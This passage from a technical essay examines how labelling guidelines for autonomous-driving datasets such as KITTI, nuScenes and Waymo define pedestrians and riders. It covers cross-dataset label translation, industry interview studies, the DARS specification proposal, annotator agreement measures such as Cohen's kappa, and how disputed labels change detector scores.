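| Construction worker | Construction worker | Pedestrian | – | – | – |
| Person inside a vehicle | – | – | – | – | – |
| Poster or reflection | – | – | – | – | – |

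The dashes are mostly in the rows for cases that also caused trouble in traffic law and the ASAM standards. An annotator given only Waymo's four classes could label a man in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, label him as a vehicle or draw no box, and the detector would learn something different from each choice. Because a class list cannot settle this, the written rules and example pictures must specify which choice is correct.

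The same output can be right in one dataset and wrong in another. A detector that classifies a man sitting on a bench as a pedestrian is correct in nuScenes but has chosen the wrong class in KITTI, at least if the tester scores the classes strictly.

KITTI also has a "Misc" class, which Voxel51 describes as a catch-all for edge cases. An annotator can use it for a scooter rider, but the label is as uninformative to a planner as "other" was in the Tempe crash. The choice of class matters for prediction too. Caesar and colleagues report average speeds of 1.3 m/s for moving pedestrians and 4 m/s for moving bicycles in nuScenes, and a scooter rider's speed is often closer to that of a bicycle.

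Waymo uses different lists of classes for its pixel labels and its box labels. For camera images labelled pixel by pixel, it uses 28 classes and separates cyclists from motorcyclists. The box labels have no class for motorcyclists, so anyone who combines the two sets has to find out how motorcyclists are handled in the box labels.

*Mixed Signals* (2025), a newer dataset, returns to the dictionary definition. It defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot", which, read literally, again excludes wheelchair users. It puts electric scooters in a separate class for mobility vehicles.

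### Which objects count

A guideline also needs rules for people who are far away, partly hidden or barely visible. Developers often add further rules when they select labels for training. For example, Caesar and colleagues trained one lidar detector only on objects that contained at least one lidar point, and a camera-based detector only on objects within 50 metres that were at least 40% visible.

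Suppose a man is about to step out from behind a parked van and only a third of him is in view. Under the 40% rule, he isn't a training example. If the training program treats everything without a label as background, it penalizes the detector for finding him. A safety engineer would want him on the object list, though the rule may be a reasonable way to keep poor examples out of the data.

Rules like these can change a score greatly. The lidar detector had an average precision of about 1% on bicycles. The same detector scored 30% when Caesar and colleagues counted only the labels and detections on roads and sidewalks. They think this is because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and hard to see. Those bicycles matter little for planning, so the second figure is probably more relevant to driving. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the tester also states which bicycles counted.

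The score also depends on the distance allowed between a detection and its label. nuScenes matches them by the distance between their centres on the ground, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results. For pedestrians, the same lidar detector had an average precision of 49.9% at 0.5 metres and 66.8% at 4 metres. The published figure of 59.7% is the average across all four limits. Only the 0.5-metre limit corresponds to the earlier requirement to locate people within 0.5 metres. At 4 metres, a detection in the middle of the lane could count as correct for a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

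Guidelines define conditions as well as objects. In nuScenes, a scene is "rainy" if there are raindrops on the windshield, whether or not rain is still falling. On average, three detectors did only slightly worse in these scenes, with changes ranging from a 10% drop to a 3% improvement, while at night their scores fell by 36% to 58%. Caesar and colleagues suggest that the broad definition partly explains why rain made little difference. A manufacturer whose ODD includes heavy rain could not rely on that result.

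Another disagreement concerns objects that only some of the sensors can see. Ma and colleagues found many boxes in PandaSet around objects that are completely invisible in the camera images. They treated these boxes as flaws and relabelled 200 frames, which gave them 4,695 visible objects. Relabelling makes sense for testing a method that starts from camera images, but a guideline written for a planner might require annotators to keep the box around a woman who has just walked behind a van, because she is still there.

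### When datasets disagree

Developers often want to train on several datasets at once, since labelling is expensive. They then have to combine labels that follow different rules.

*Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo with two collections of street images, Cityscapes and nuImages. In Waymo and nuImages, one box covers both the cyclist and the bicycle, though the two datasets use different class names. In Cityscapes, the rider and the bicycle have separate boxes. If a street contains three cyclists, a detector that has perfectly learned the Waymo rule outputs three boxes. The Cityscapes labels would contain six, so recall can't exceed 50% even if the tester treats the class names as equivalent.

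Renaming the classes solves only part of the problem. Waymo's "vehicle" covers nine vehicle classes in nuImages, so a program can replace all nine names with one. To convert Waymo's labels to nuImages classes, someone has to look at each vehicle to find out what it is. Sometimes neither dataset's list is more detailed than the other's; for example, a police vehicle in nuImages may be a car or a motorcycle in Cityscapes.

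People can relabel the images by hand, as Lambert and colleagues' composite dataset MSeg (2020) required. Kennerley and colleagues point out that if the definitions differ a lot, this may amount to labelling everything from scratch. They tried to automate the translation instead:

1. They trained one detector on each of the three datasets, so that each detector learned the rules of its own dataset.
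2. They ran each detector on the images of the other two datasets, which produced six sets of predicted labels.
3. They trained another model on the human labels together with these predictions, so that it learned how labels under one set of rules correspond to labels under another.
4. They used this model to translate the other datasets' labels into the rules of the target dataset, and trained a final detector on the combined data.

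The model keeps classes with the same name separate, because they may not mean the same thing, and learns from the images how they are related.

The researchers used 3,000 images from each dataset and measured average precision, in percent, under the target dataset's own rules.

| Training data | Cityscapes | nuImages | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target dataset only | 55.2 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| With other images, labelled by the target dataset's detector | 56.9 | 40.6 | 45.6 |
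| With other images and translated labels | 59.6 | 41.5 | 47.9 |

The method in the second row doesn't use the human labels that came with the other images. Translating those labels added a further 2.7 points for Cityscapes, 0.9 for nuImages and 2.3 for Waymo, so labels made under different rules still contain useful information. The experiment didn't include a detector trained on the pooled labels without translation, so it doesn't show how much damage the mismatch alone would do.

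Datasets with the same classes can also differ in how their boxes are drawn. Kennerley and colleagues repeated the experiment with four datasets that have consistent classes but very different sizes. On the smallest, ACDC, which has 1,571 images, average precision rose from 45.0% to 53.4%. Much of the gain probably came from having more images, since images labelled by ACDC's own detector had already raised average precision to 50.7%. On BDD100K, which has almost 70,000 images, average precision fell from 57.2% to 56.1%, though it reached 57.6% after twice as much training.

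They also compared their results with an earlier method by Liao and colleagues (2024), which corrects only how the boxes are drawn. For this test, they transferred labels from Synscapes, a set of computer-generated street scenes, to Cityscapes, which has the same classes. On a stricter measure of average precision, the baseline without transfer scored 38.7%, and adding automatically generated labels without correction reduced this to 36.9%. Liao and colleagues' method scored 39.7% and the newer one 39.6%, both only about one point above the baseline.

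A detector may do badly on a new dataset for reasons other than different labelling rules. Ma and colleagues trained a lidar detector on Argoverse 2, converted its classes to those of nuScenes, and tested it on nuScenes, where it scored 3.6%. They attribute this mainly to the lidar sensors, which differ in range, viewing angle and the number of points they record. A low score on another company's data is therefore weak evidence that the two companies define their classes differently.

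### Giving the guideline to a model

Human annotators learn the rules from a guideline, so a model that processes text and images might do the same. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out that the nuImages instructions suit this because they combine text with pictures of what does and doesn't belong to a class.

The models of that time did poorly without such help. On nuImages, the best of three detectors not trained on the dataset had an average precision of 14.3%, and another, RegionCLIP, scored 2.3%. When the researchers gave RegionCLIP the correct location of every object, so that it only had to choose the class, it still scored only 26.4% overall and 3.9% on the rarest classes. Much of the difficulty was in finding the objects, but RegionCLIP also often failed to assign the dataset's classes correctly.

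Ma and colleagues later tested how far a guideline could help. Their method receives the description of each class and four to eight example images, but no examples of the three-dimensional boxes it has to draw. It works in three stages:

- GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reads the class description and suggests search terms. The researchers keep the terms that work best on a small labelled set, and use them with the example images to adapt a detector called GroundingDINO.
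- The adapted detector finds objects in the camera images, and a program picks out the lidar points that belong to each one.
- GPT-4o estimates each object's size and orientation, and a search program places a box of that size where it best fits the points.

The method had an average precision of 25.4% on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, compared with 12.1% for the best earlier method. It did much better on some classes of people than on others.

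| Class | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Adult | 63.3% |
| Stroller | 47.0% |
| Construction worker | 31.1% |
| Personal mobility | 12.8% |
| Child | 5.4% |
| Police officer | 3.6% |

The method may have scored low on children because it detected many of them but labelled them as adults. This benchmark counts that as an error, but the official nuScenes score does not. A company using the method to label children would still need people to check the results.

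Ma and colleagues say that earlier methods neglect rare but important classes such as wheelchairs, and that theirs considers all the classes. But wheelchairs aren't among the 18 nuScenes classes they tested, so the results don't show whether a model can apply the written rule for wheelchair users.

The overall improvement is also a poor measure of how well the model interpreted the guideline, because more than half of it, 7.2 of the 13.3 percentage points, came from placing and scoring the boxes better. The effect of the text is easier to see in the camera images, before boxes are placed in three dimensions. Replacing the original class names with GPT-4o's terms raised the average precision there from 16.9% to 18.2%, and training on the example images raised it to 20.8%. For "child", the best search phrase was "single little short youth children", which describes a child's appearance to a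 detector but isn't a rule that a human annotator could apply.

The score is also a poor test of the rule that a bicycle's box must include its rider. The rider sits above the bicycle, so a box around the bicycle alone has nearly the same centre on the ground and can still count as a match. The overlap score for camera images may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose a bicycle is 1 metre high, the rider's head is at 1.8 metres, and both are equally wide from the front. The boxes with and without the rider then have an IoU of 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Ma and colleagues used. A tester would have to check the height of the boxes to find out whether a model follows the rule.

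In one failure, a model did depart from the guideline. The nuScenes annotators had drawn a single box around a crowd of bicycles, but the detector drew one around each bicycle. All of these boxes counted as false positives, although they were correct by the ordinary meaning of "bicycle". Results were similar with GPT-4o and with Qwen, a model from another company. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions more closely.

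*Roboflow100-VL* (2025) has GPT-4o write labelling instructions from example images. The researchers gave it the nuImages instructions as a template and a few images from another dataset, and asked for instructions that would let an annotator recreate the labels in those images. Recreating the labels is a useful test of whether the instructions are clear. But if wheelchair users have no box in the examples, the instructions that best reproduce those labels will require annotators to leave wheelchair users unlabelled.

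## How are labelling guidelines written in industry, and where do they fail as requirements?

Few companies publish their labelling guidelines, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from interviews with people who write and use them. Two rounds of interviews in the European car industry, about three years apart, describe how a guideline passes between companies and what goes wrong in the process.

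### From carmaker to annotator

A carmaker often works with a supplier on the perception function, and an annotation firm labels the recordings. The requirement has to pass through all of these companies. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. One participant could work out from the vehicle's function roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to label. The necessary labelling precision depends on the software, so the developers have to translate the requirement again, and information can be lost in each translation.

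Unusual scenes caused confusion even when the question was simple. At one company, annotators recorded whether another vehicle was in the test vehicle's lane, but it was unclear what to record while the test vehicle was changing lanes. Some clients also sent precise requirements that nobody could meet with the recordings those clients supplied. One participant said that companies have to develop the specification step by step with their suppliers.

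*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports that a participant in the same interviews, who worked on autonomous driving, was less worried about boxes that were two pixels off than about objects whose class changed from one image to the next. The classes changed because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently. At a later workshop with 25 people from industry, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, but only about 5 of the 31, one more than each of the runners-up.

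Saeeda and colleagues conducted their 19 interviews later, between September 2024 and February 2025. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, has an almost identical list of participants and apparently draws on the same interviews. It quotes a researcher who said that a carmaker's instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. An expert at an annotation firm said that the firm frequently revises its clients' guidelines to improve efficiency. Teams that label their own data may explain the rules only in meetings, and people easily forget them. A supervisor may also change a finished label after interpreting the rule differently.

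Suppose a carmaker wants annotators to draw a box around the whole body of a partly hidden pedestrian, estimating the parts they can't see. The annotation firm simplifies this to "label what you can see", which saves time. If a man's legs are behind a parked car, his box no longer shows where his feet touch the road, and the software may misjudge his distance. The firm has changed the perception requirement, and the carmaker may not find out until the detector fails a test.

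### Five problems with guidelines

Saeeda and colleagues sort the problems into five groups:

- Guidelines do not cover enough edge cases, which are rare or ambiguous scenes.
- Their wording is ambiguous, and so are many of the images.
- They change while annotators are already working.
- Teams and annotation firms apply inconsistent rules, often because they make them up as the project goes along.
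- Companies lack money, time, trained staff or suitable tools. In one case, a team halved its manual checks from 10% to 5%.

According to the researchers, unclear requirements lead to inconsistent annotation, which produces poor training data and, in turn, a less reliable perception function.

Their example is whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If annotators label half of the workers as pedestrians and leave the rest unlabelled, a detector trained with common methods tends to give a worker a score near 0.5, the share of similar people who have the label. If the developers discard every detection below 0.6, the planner may receive no record of a worker standing in the lane. The test labels probably have the same split. If a test contains 100 workers and annotators labelled 50, a detector that finds all 100 scores as many errors (50 false positives) as one that finds none (50 false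 negatives).

Interviews are a good way to discover how such gaps arise, since datasets do not record rule changes made in meetings, but they do not measure how often the gaps arise or how much harm they do. A data scientist said that fixing labelling errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as proper labelling would have, but this is one person's account. The researchers also did not compare detectors trained under clear and unclear guidelines, so the claim that unclear guidelines lead to worse detectors rests on the participants' experience. The participants were researchers, engineers and other experts, not ordinary annotators, so most of what they said about annotators' understanding is second-hand.

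### When the rules change mid-project

If a client adds a new property to the guideline, the annotation firm may have to send finished batches back for correction, as one participant described. As with labels from different datasets, a program can merge old classes by renaming them but cannot split them that way. If the new version separates scooter riders from pedestrians, someone has to recheck every object already labelled as a pedestrian.

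If a company changes its labelling guideline without relabelling old data, its dataset will contain labels that follow two different requirements. Suppose the old and new versions classify scooter riders differently, and a test set contains 100 riders, 40 labelled under the old version and 60 under the new one. A detector that classifies all 100 as the new version requires will score only 60% on them, and its developers may spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

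The head of research at a supplier wanted a record of which version of the labelling guidelines each batch followed. With that record, a tester could see that all 40 apparent errors come from the older batches. Saeeda and colleagues report that companies put their guidelines under version control, but also that missing version control causes inconsistencies, so practice evidently varies.

### The DARS proposal

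Some of the same researchers helped propose a more formal way to write these rules. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) divides the task between two documents. The first, the Annotation Negotiation Card, records what the companies agree before labelling begins. Its six fields appear below with entries from the paper's example, an emergency braking system for city streets.

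| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Missing any road user within 50 metres is a safety failure |
| Operational context and representation plan | Dense city centres; wheelchair users make up at least 10% of road users in the data |
| Ethical and legal constraints | Blur faces and number plates before annotators see the images |
| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | Definitions of "pedestrian" and "rider"; delivery in OpenLABEL format |
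| Quality assurance and feedback | Weekly audit of 10% of the delivered data; weekly call about unclear cases |
| Guideline governance | The head of the data team approves every change; each batch carries a version number |

The governance field directly addresses interviewees' complaints about altered guidelines. The annotation firm can no longer simplify a rule on its own, and a major new version requires all annotators to retrain. But the example has no rule for relabelling finished batches.

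The example defines a pedestrian as any live person on foot, whether walking, running or standing, and includes people pushing a bicycle or scooter. People riding one are "riders", as are wheelchair users, who get an additional label because they move more slowly than other riders. A construction worker on foot is therefore a pedestrian, and the label doesn't show that he is working. A man who has collapsed in the road fits neither definition, and annotators would have to flag him for review.

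The second document, the Scenario-Based Annotation Specification, contains the individual rules. Each has the form "When [stimulus], in [context], the annotator shall [action], with [constraint]", although the constraint is optional. There are three types of scenario:

- Standard scenarios cover ordinary cases, such as a person walking along a street.
- Edge-case scenarios cover rare or complicated cases that still belong in the data, such as a wheelchair user.
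- Exception scenarios cover data that annotators should flag instead of labelling normally, such as an image too blurred to classify or a highway scene in a project about city driving.

### A reflection in a shop window

One of the edge-case rules in the example concerns reflections:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Robustness-1 |
| Scenario type | Edge case |
| Link to the card | Representation plan |
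| Stimulus | An object appears on a reflective surface, but no physical object corresponds to it in 3D space |
| Context | Urban environment |
| Response | Ignore the object |
| Rationale | Reflections create ghost objects, which lead to false braking |
| Acceptance criterion | A random audit finds no false positives on reflective surfaces |

The template also calls for a picture of the case.

Suppose the woman behind the parked van is reflected in a shop window. Read literally, this rule does not cover her reflection, because it corresponds to a physical object, the woman herself. The intended condition is presumably that there is no object where the reflection appears to be. An engineer could state this in the stimulus, and annotators could then check that place in the lidar data.

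With the wording fixed, annotators would leave the reflection unlabelled, and the detector would learn to treat it as background. This would reduce false braking but also lose the warning that such a reflection can give. An engineer who understood the rule's purpose from the rationale could propose a separate "reflection" label, which might prevent false braking without losing that warning.

The acceptance criterion can miss a repeated labelling error. In the example, the annotation firm delivers 1,000 frames a week and the auditors check 100 of them. The card requires shop windows or similar glass fronts in at least 10% of the data, so the auditors might see about ten such frames, and only some of these would show a reflected person. An annotator who labels every reflection as a pedestrian could pass several audits. Sampling only from frames with glass would be a better test for this error.

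### How well does DARS prevent errors?

Peng and colleagues evaluated their proposal, DARS, against the 18 types of labelling error in Saeeda and colleagues' companion paper. Six types concern completeness (such as missing attributes), five accuracy (such as wrong classes) and seven consistency (such as disagreement between annotators). Peng and colleagues identified 44 root causes of these errors and looked for a part of DARS that addresses each one. The card addresses 29 of the causes and the specification 18, with some overlap, and together they address at least one cause of every type of error. Peng and colleagues conclude that many errors come from poor agreement between the companies rather than from careless labelling.

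This comparison shows that DARS has a place to record most of the relevant decisions. The researchers have not yet tested whether annotators make fewer errors with it in a working annotation project. The counts also give every cause of error the same weight. If fatigue causes most of the errors in a dataset, DARS may make little difference, since it does not prevent fatigue.

The evaluation is not independent either. The researchers designed parts of DARS around recommendations from the 2024–25 interviews, and the list of errors apparently comes from the same interviews, so a good match is unsurprising. Four industry experts reviewed the list and found it useful, but they did not review DARS. The list may also omit dangerous errors that few people mentioned, because Saeeda and colleagues started with 64 candidates and removed those that came up three times or fewer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge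 that their own judgement may have biased the comparison, and they plan trials with industry.

### Short guidelines or complete ones?

A data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that a guideline cannot be very concise and also cover every detail. A quality expert added that trying to specify edge cases only reveals more exceptions. But the expert whose firm revises its clients' guidelines said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. Annotators may also have a time limit. Heyn and colleagues give the example of 20 seconds per image, which leaves no time to search a long document.

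DARS makes each rule easier to read and check but does not reduce the number of rules. At half a page each, 280 rules would fill 140 pages. Some interviewees suggested showing tips inside the labelling tool, so that an annotator who selects "rider" sees the rule about wheelchairs. The tip helps only if the annotator thinks to select "rider" for someone in a wheelchair.

A short guideline can instead tell annotators to mark unclear cases and leave the decision to an engineer. In the earlier interviews, one participant said nobody had properly defined what annotators should do when unsure, and suggested that a wrong label might be worse than an uncertain one.

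Experiments with medical images offer some evidence on which kind of instruction works. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. 156 of them worked for four professional labelling companies, and the rest were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions: a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and uncommon cases, and the longer text with pictures.

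They compared each annotation with a reference using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the annotation + area of the reference)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers counted a score of 0 as a severe error.

The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding pictures to it reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52%. With the longer text and pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the minimal text, so a 20% chance of a severe error would drop to about 8.5%. Pictures helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, pictures did not significantly improve their outlines.

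Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. The annotators expected both detailed text and pictures to help, but the experiment confirmed only the benefit of pictures. This is a reason for caution about recommendations based only on interviews, including those in the automotive studies.

A second check by the annotation company may not make up for poor instructions. *Quality Assured* (2024) tested the internal quality checks at four companies and found that they brought only marginal improvements. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did much better than those with poorer instructions, even when the company checked the second group's work.

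These results may not carry over fully to street scenes. The surgical images had high-quality reference annotations, and the task was to find and outline one kind of object, whereas annotators of street scenes must also choose between classes. A picture of a child on a kick scooter labelled "rider" would convey the company's decision quickly, but the company has to make that decision first. The picture also would not show whether the rule covers an adult standing on an electric scooter, so the guideline still needs some text.

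Participants in the automotive interviews recommended testing a guideline in small trials before adopting it fully. A company could give one group of annotators the written rule on reflections and another group the same rule with pictures, then count how often each group labels the woman in the shop window.

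## What is the ground truth when labels are disputed?

A tester scores a detector against one set of labels, so when annotators disagree about an object, someone has to choose which label to use. More annotators or better sensors can settle some of these disputes, but others remain until someone rewrites the guideline or decides what the concept should cover.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from slips. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), one of five people labelling the same street scenes called a pedestrian a bicycle and a cyclist a pedestrian, apparently by swapping the two, while the other four agreed on the right labels. Using more annotators and taking the majority label removes most errors of this kind. If each annotator independently slips on 5% of objects and there are two possible labels, the majority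 of three annotators is wrong on only about 0.7%.

Extra annotators don't help when the image lacks the evidence. The same five annotators also had to record each person's gender, and some declined to do so for someone who was looking into a shop window and whose face and hair they couldn't see. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, describe a similar problem with a common rule that counts a cyclist with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. The rule is clear, but in many images a car or a blur hides the foot. A second camera or an earlier frame might show it.

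Annotators can also disagree when the image is clear, because they interpret the guideline differently. Suppose the guideline says that people walking or standing are pedestrians and people on bicycles are riders. A man sitting on his bicycle at a red light with one foot on the kerb fits both descriptions reasonably well. Asking more annotators would reveal the ambiguity, but someone would still have to rewrite the guideline to remove it. The foot rule does this by counting a cyclist with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

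Rewriting the requirement resolves a labeling dispute only if everyone agrees on what the company meant. If one engineer wants a child on a kick scooter to count as a pedestrian because the law protects her as one, and another wants her to count as a rider because of her speed, they disagree about the concept. Sharper images or more annotators wouldn't settle that, so whoever is responsible for the requirement has to decide.

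Such disagreement can be common in labels for driving decisions. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable actions in 1,768 driving samples, and their lists differed for 21.49% of them. The lists differed for 35.63% of the road hazard samples, which the paper attributes to genuine ambiguity, such as whether to stay cautiously in the lane or steer around the hazard. The measure is strict, since one extra action on one list counts as a disagreement.

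### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who guessed would still agree on some images. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their own share of "yes" and "no" answers but gave them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

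In an invented case, two annotators judge whether each of 200 image crops shows a pedestrian. Both say yes to 90 and no to 70. They disagree on the other 40, and each says yes to 20 of those.

- Observed agreement is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80.
- Each annotator says yes to 110 crops (0.55) and no to 90 (0.45), so expected agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.
- Kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

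According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. The unrounded value here is 0.596, and agreement on one more crop would raise it above 0.6, which seems too small a difference for a vehicle's safety to depend on.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one answer is rare. Suppose the annotators look for police officers instead. Both say yes to 4 crops and no to 188, and they disagree on the remaining 8, with each saying yes to 4 of them. They agree on 96% of the crops, but kappa is only about 0.48, because two people who nearly always say no would nearly always agree by chance. The low value is a useful warning here, since they agreed on only 4 of the 12 crops in which either of them saw an officer. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, reports a real case in which the first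 two annotators also agreed on 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.562.

Neither measure identifies the cause of a dispute. The 40 disputed crops in the first example could be unrelated mistakes, or they could all show wheelchair users. High agreement can also mislead, since kappa can be 1 even if both annotators take "pedestrian" to exclude wheelchair users. The companies that Saeeda and colleagues studied use kappa, but find agreement hard to measure on edge cases because these have no definitive ground truth.

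### One detector, three scores

Suppose a test contains 100 people walking and 20 who are seated or using wheelchairs. A detector finds 95 of the first group and 8 of the second, and reports nothing else. Its score depends on how the labeling guideline classifies the second group.

| Seated people and wheelchair users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Do not count as pedestrians | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% | 95 ÷ 103 ≈ 92% |
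| Count as pedestrians | 103 ÷ 120 ≈ 86% | 103 ÷ 103 = 100% |
| Are ignored in scoring | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% | 95 ÷ 95 = 100% |

If the requirement is 90% recall, the detector passes under the narrow convention and fails under the broad one. The 8 extra detections, which are correct under the broad convention, count as errors under the narrow one, so a developer working to the narrow convention would have a reason to train the detector not to make them. Ignoring the group produces the best scores, although the detector missed 12 of the 20 people in it.

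A test report could give the scores under both the narrow and the broad convention. An assessor would then see that the result depends on how the concept is defined, and could ask who chose the definition.

### How many labels are wrong?

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, checked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset that has a separate class for seated people. They replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two simpler questions about whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. At least 11 annotators answered each question for every box. The researchers multiplied the share who said "human" by the share who said "walking, running or standing" to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

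The original labels marked 896 pedestrians. The researchers found that the annotators had missed 97 others and drawn badly fitting boxes around 109, which they summarize as at least 18% missing or inaccurate labels. That count excludes people less than 25 pixels high, boxes with a probability below 0.8, and KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the annotators did not label objects. Without these exclusions, the figure is 49%. The strictest settings they list also exclude anyone under 40 pixels high and would give about 13% by the same formula. Three of the six researchers worked for an annotation-quality firm, which has an interest in such findings, but they published the counts for every setting.

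Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to seven KITTI classes and three other datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI but only by 5.1% in Cityscapes. In the KITTI images set aside for training, the count of missing objects again depended heavily on the definition:

| Objects that count as missing | Number |
|---|---|
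| All | 17,371 |
| Only those outside "don't care" regions | 4,933 |
| Also at least 40 pixels high | 425 |
| Also with a probability of at least 0.8 | 310 |

The researchers found no explicit KITTI annotation guideline, so they wrote their own, which required labels for every visible object. The original annotators may therefore have left out many of the 17,371 objects on purpose. But some of the 310 would matter to any planner.

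*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a smaller check with a similar result. Correcting 97 KITTI images with 566 boxes added 430 boxes and removed 41. All but five of the added boxes were for cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

The 2026 study found 829 wrong classes in the same KITTI images, far fewer than the missing boxes. Disputes about the concept may still be common, because the researchers counted a wrong class only where an old and a new box nearly coincided. If an annotator decided that somebody wasn't a pedestrian and drew no box, the case appears as a missing box. Such decisions may account for some of the increase in labels for seated people, from 182 to 801, which was the largest relative increase of any class.

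The new labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. The average precision of RT-DETR-L, which was trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%. Grounding DINO, which searches for objects by their names, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because many detections previously counted as false positives now had labels. The researchers say that the ranking of models stayed largely stable across datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. A manufacturer choosing between these two detectors by score would therefore pick RT-DETR-L under the original labels and Grounding DINO under the new ones.

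### Can a detector agree with annotators who disagree?

If two careful annotators label the same images differently, no detector can match both of them perfectly. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) tried to estimate the highest score a detector can reach when labels contradict each other in this way. They used LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,203 classes, because two people had independently labelled 5,000 of its images under the same guideline.

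Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one person's labels as the ground truth and scored the other person's as if a detector had produced them, switching the roles at random. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples, each with a tenth of the images. The average precision was between about 62.6% and 67.5% in 95% of the samples. The best detector at the time scored 66.8%, so they concluded that label quality, not the models, was now the main limit on performance on this dataset.

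Differences between annotators included missed objects, mismatched classes and boxes drawn by different rules. In one kitchen, one annotator included a drawer in a cupboard's box and the other left it out.

The range is a useful warning but not a strict ceiling because, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out, a model could exceed it by learning the convention that most annotators follow. The comparison also favours the model because it can add low-confidence boxes that may raise its average precision, while every human box counts as equally certain. The conclusion also does not hold everywhere. On chest X-rays, the estimated limit was 44% to 50%, but the best model reached only 31.4%.

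None of these is a driving dataset, and the comparison used models from 2024 or earlier. A company could repeat the procedure on its own recordings by having two people label a sample independently. If they agreed on only 90% of pedestrians, a detector that scored 99% against one person's labels would have learned some of that person's labeling habits.

### Adjudication and majority votes

In adjudication, an expert or a small group examines each dispute and chooses the final label. This suits disputes over the guideline, particularly if the adjudicator adds each decision to the guideline. The final labels can look more certain than they are, because disputed labels look the same in the finished dataset as those nobody questioned.

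For *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, four students each labelled a quarter of the images. Two of them then reviewed the whole set, and the project lead decided the cases that discussion couldn't settle. No two people labelled every image independently, so nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed. The paper acknowledges this and advises readers to interpret scores for subjective attributes only relative to its own labels. *CoLT-Drive* also adjudicated its disputes, but first published the 21.49% disagreement rate, so an assessor knows how much of the ground truth depended on a ruling.

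A majority vote is cheaper and removes most careless errors, but when annotators disagree about what the concept covers, it can give similar cases different labels. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a child on a kick scooter a pedestrian and 40% a rider. If 11 randomly chosen annotators vote on each of 100 such children, about 75 children will be labeled pedestrians and 25 riders. The detector then learns from contradictory labels, and an assessor who sees only the winning class can't tell a vote of 6 to 5 from one of 11 to 0. With a thousand voters per child, the labels would be consistent, but they would reflect most annotators' definition of a pedestrian, which may not be the right one for the vehicle.

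### Leaving disputed objects out

Many datasets exclude some areas or objects from scoring, such as KITTI's "don't care" regions. This is reasonable for a distant crowd that nobody can count, but it also excludes people whom the vehicle could hit.

Schwirten and colleagues tested what happens when developers remove ambiguous people from the data. Their measure of ambiguity starts from annotators' answers to whether an object is a human being:

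ambiguity = 1 − (share of definite answers) × 2 × |share of "yes" among definite answers − ½|

If 6 of 10 annotators say yes, 2 say no and 2 can't tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6. It is 0 if everybody says yes and 1 if nobody can tell.

Schwirten and colleagues trained a detector on EuroCity Persons, a collection of European street scenes, with and without the people whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more. Removing those people from the training data improved precision and slightly reduced recall, most noticeably for partly hidden people. Removing them from the test data improved every score for both versions of the detector, as the researchers expected. They had estimated the annotators' answers with a model instead of asking people, so the exact threshold deserves some caution.

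The ambiguous cases included a disproportionate number of people behind other objects. A test that excludes these cases would tend to exclude people stepping out from behind parked vans, and the score would rise without any change in the detector. An assessor should therefore ask how many people the test excluded and how close they were to the vehicle carrying the detector.

### Keeping the disagreement

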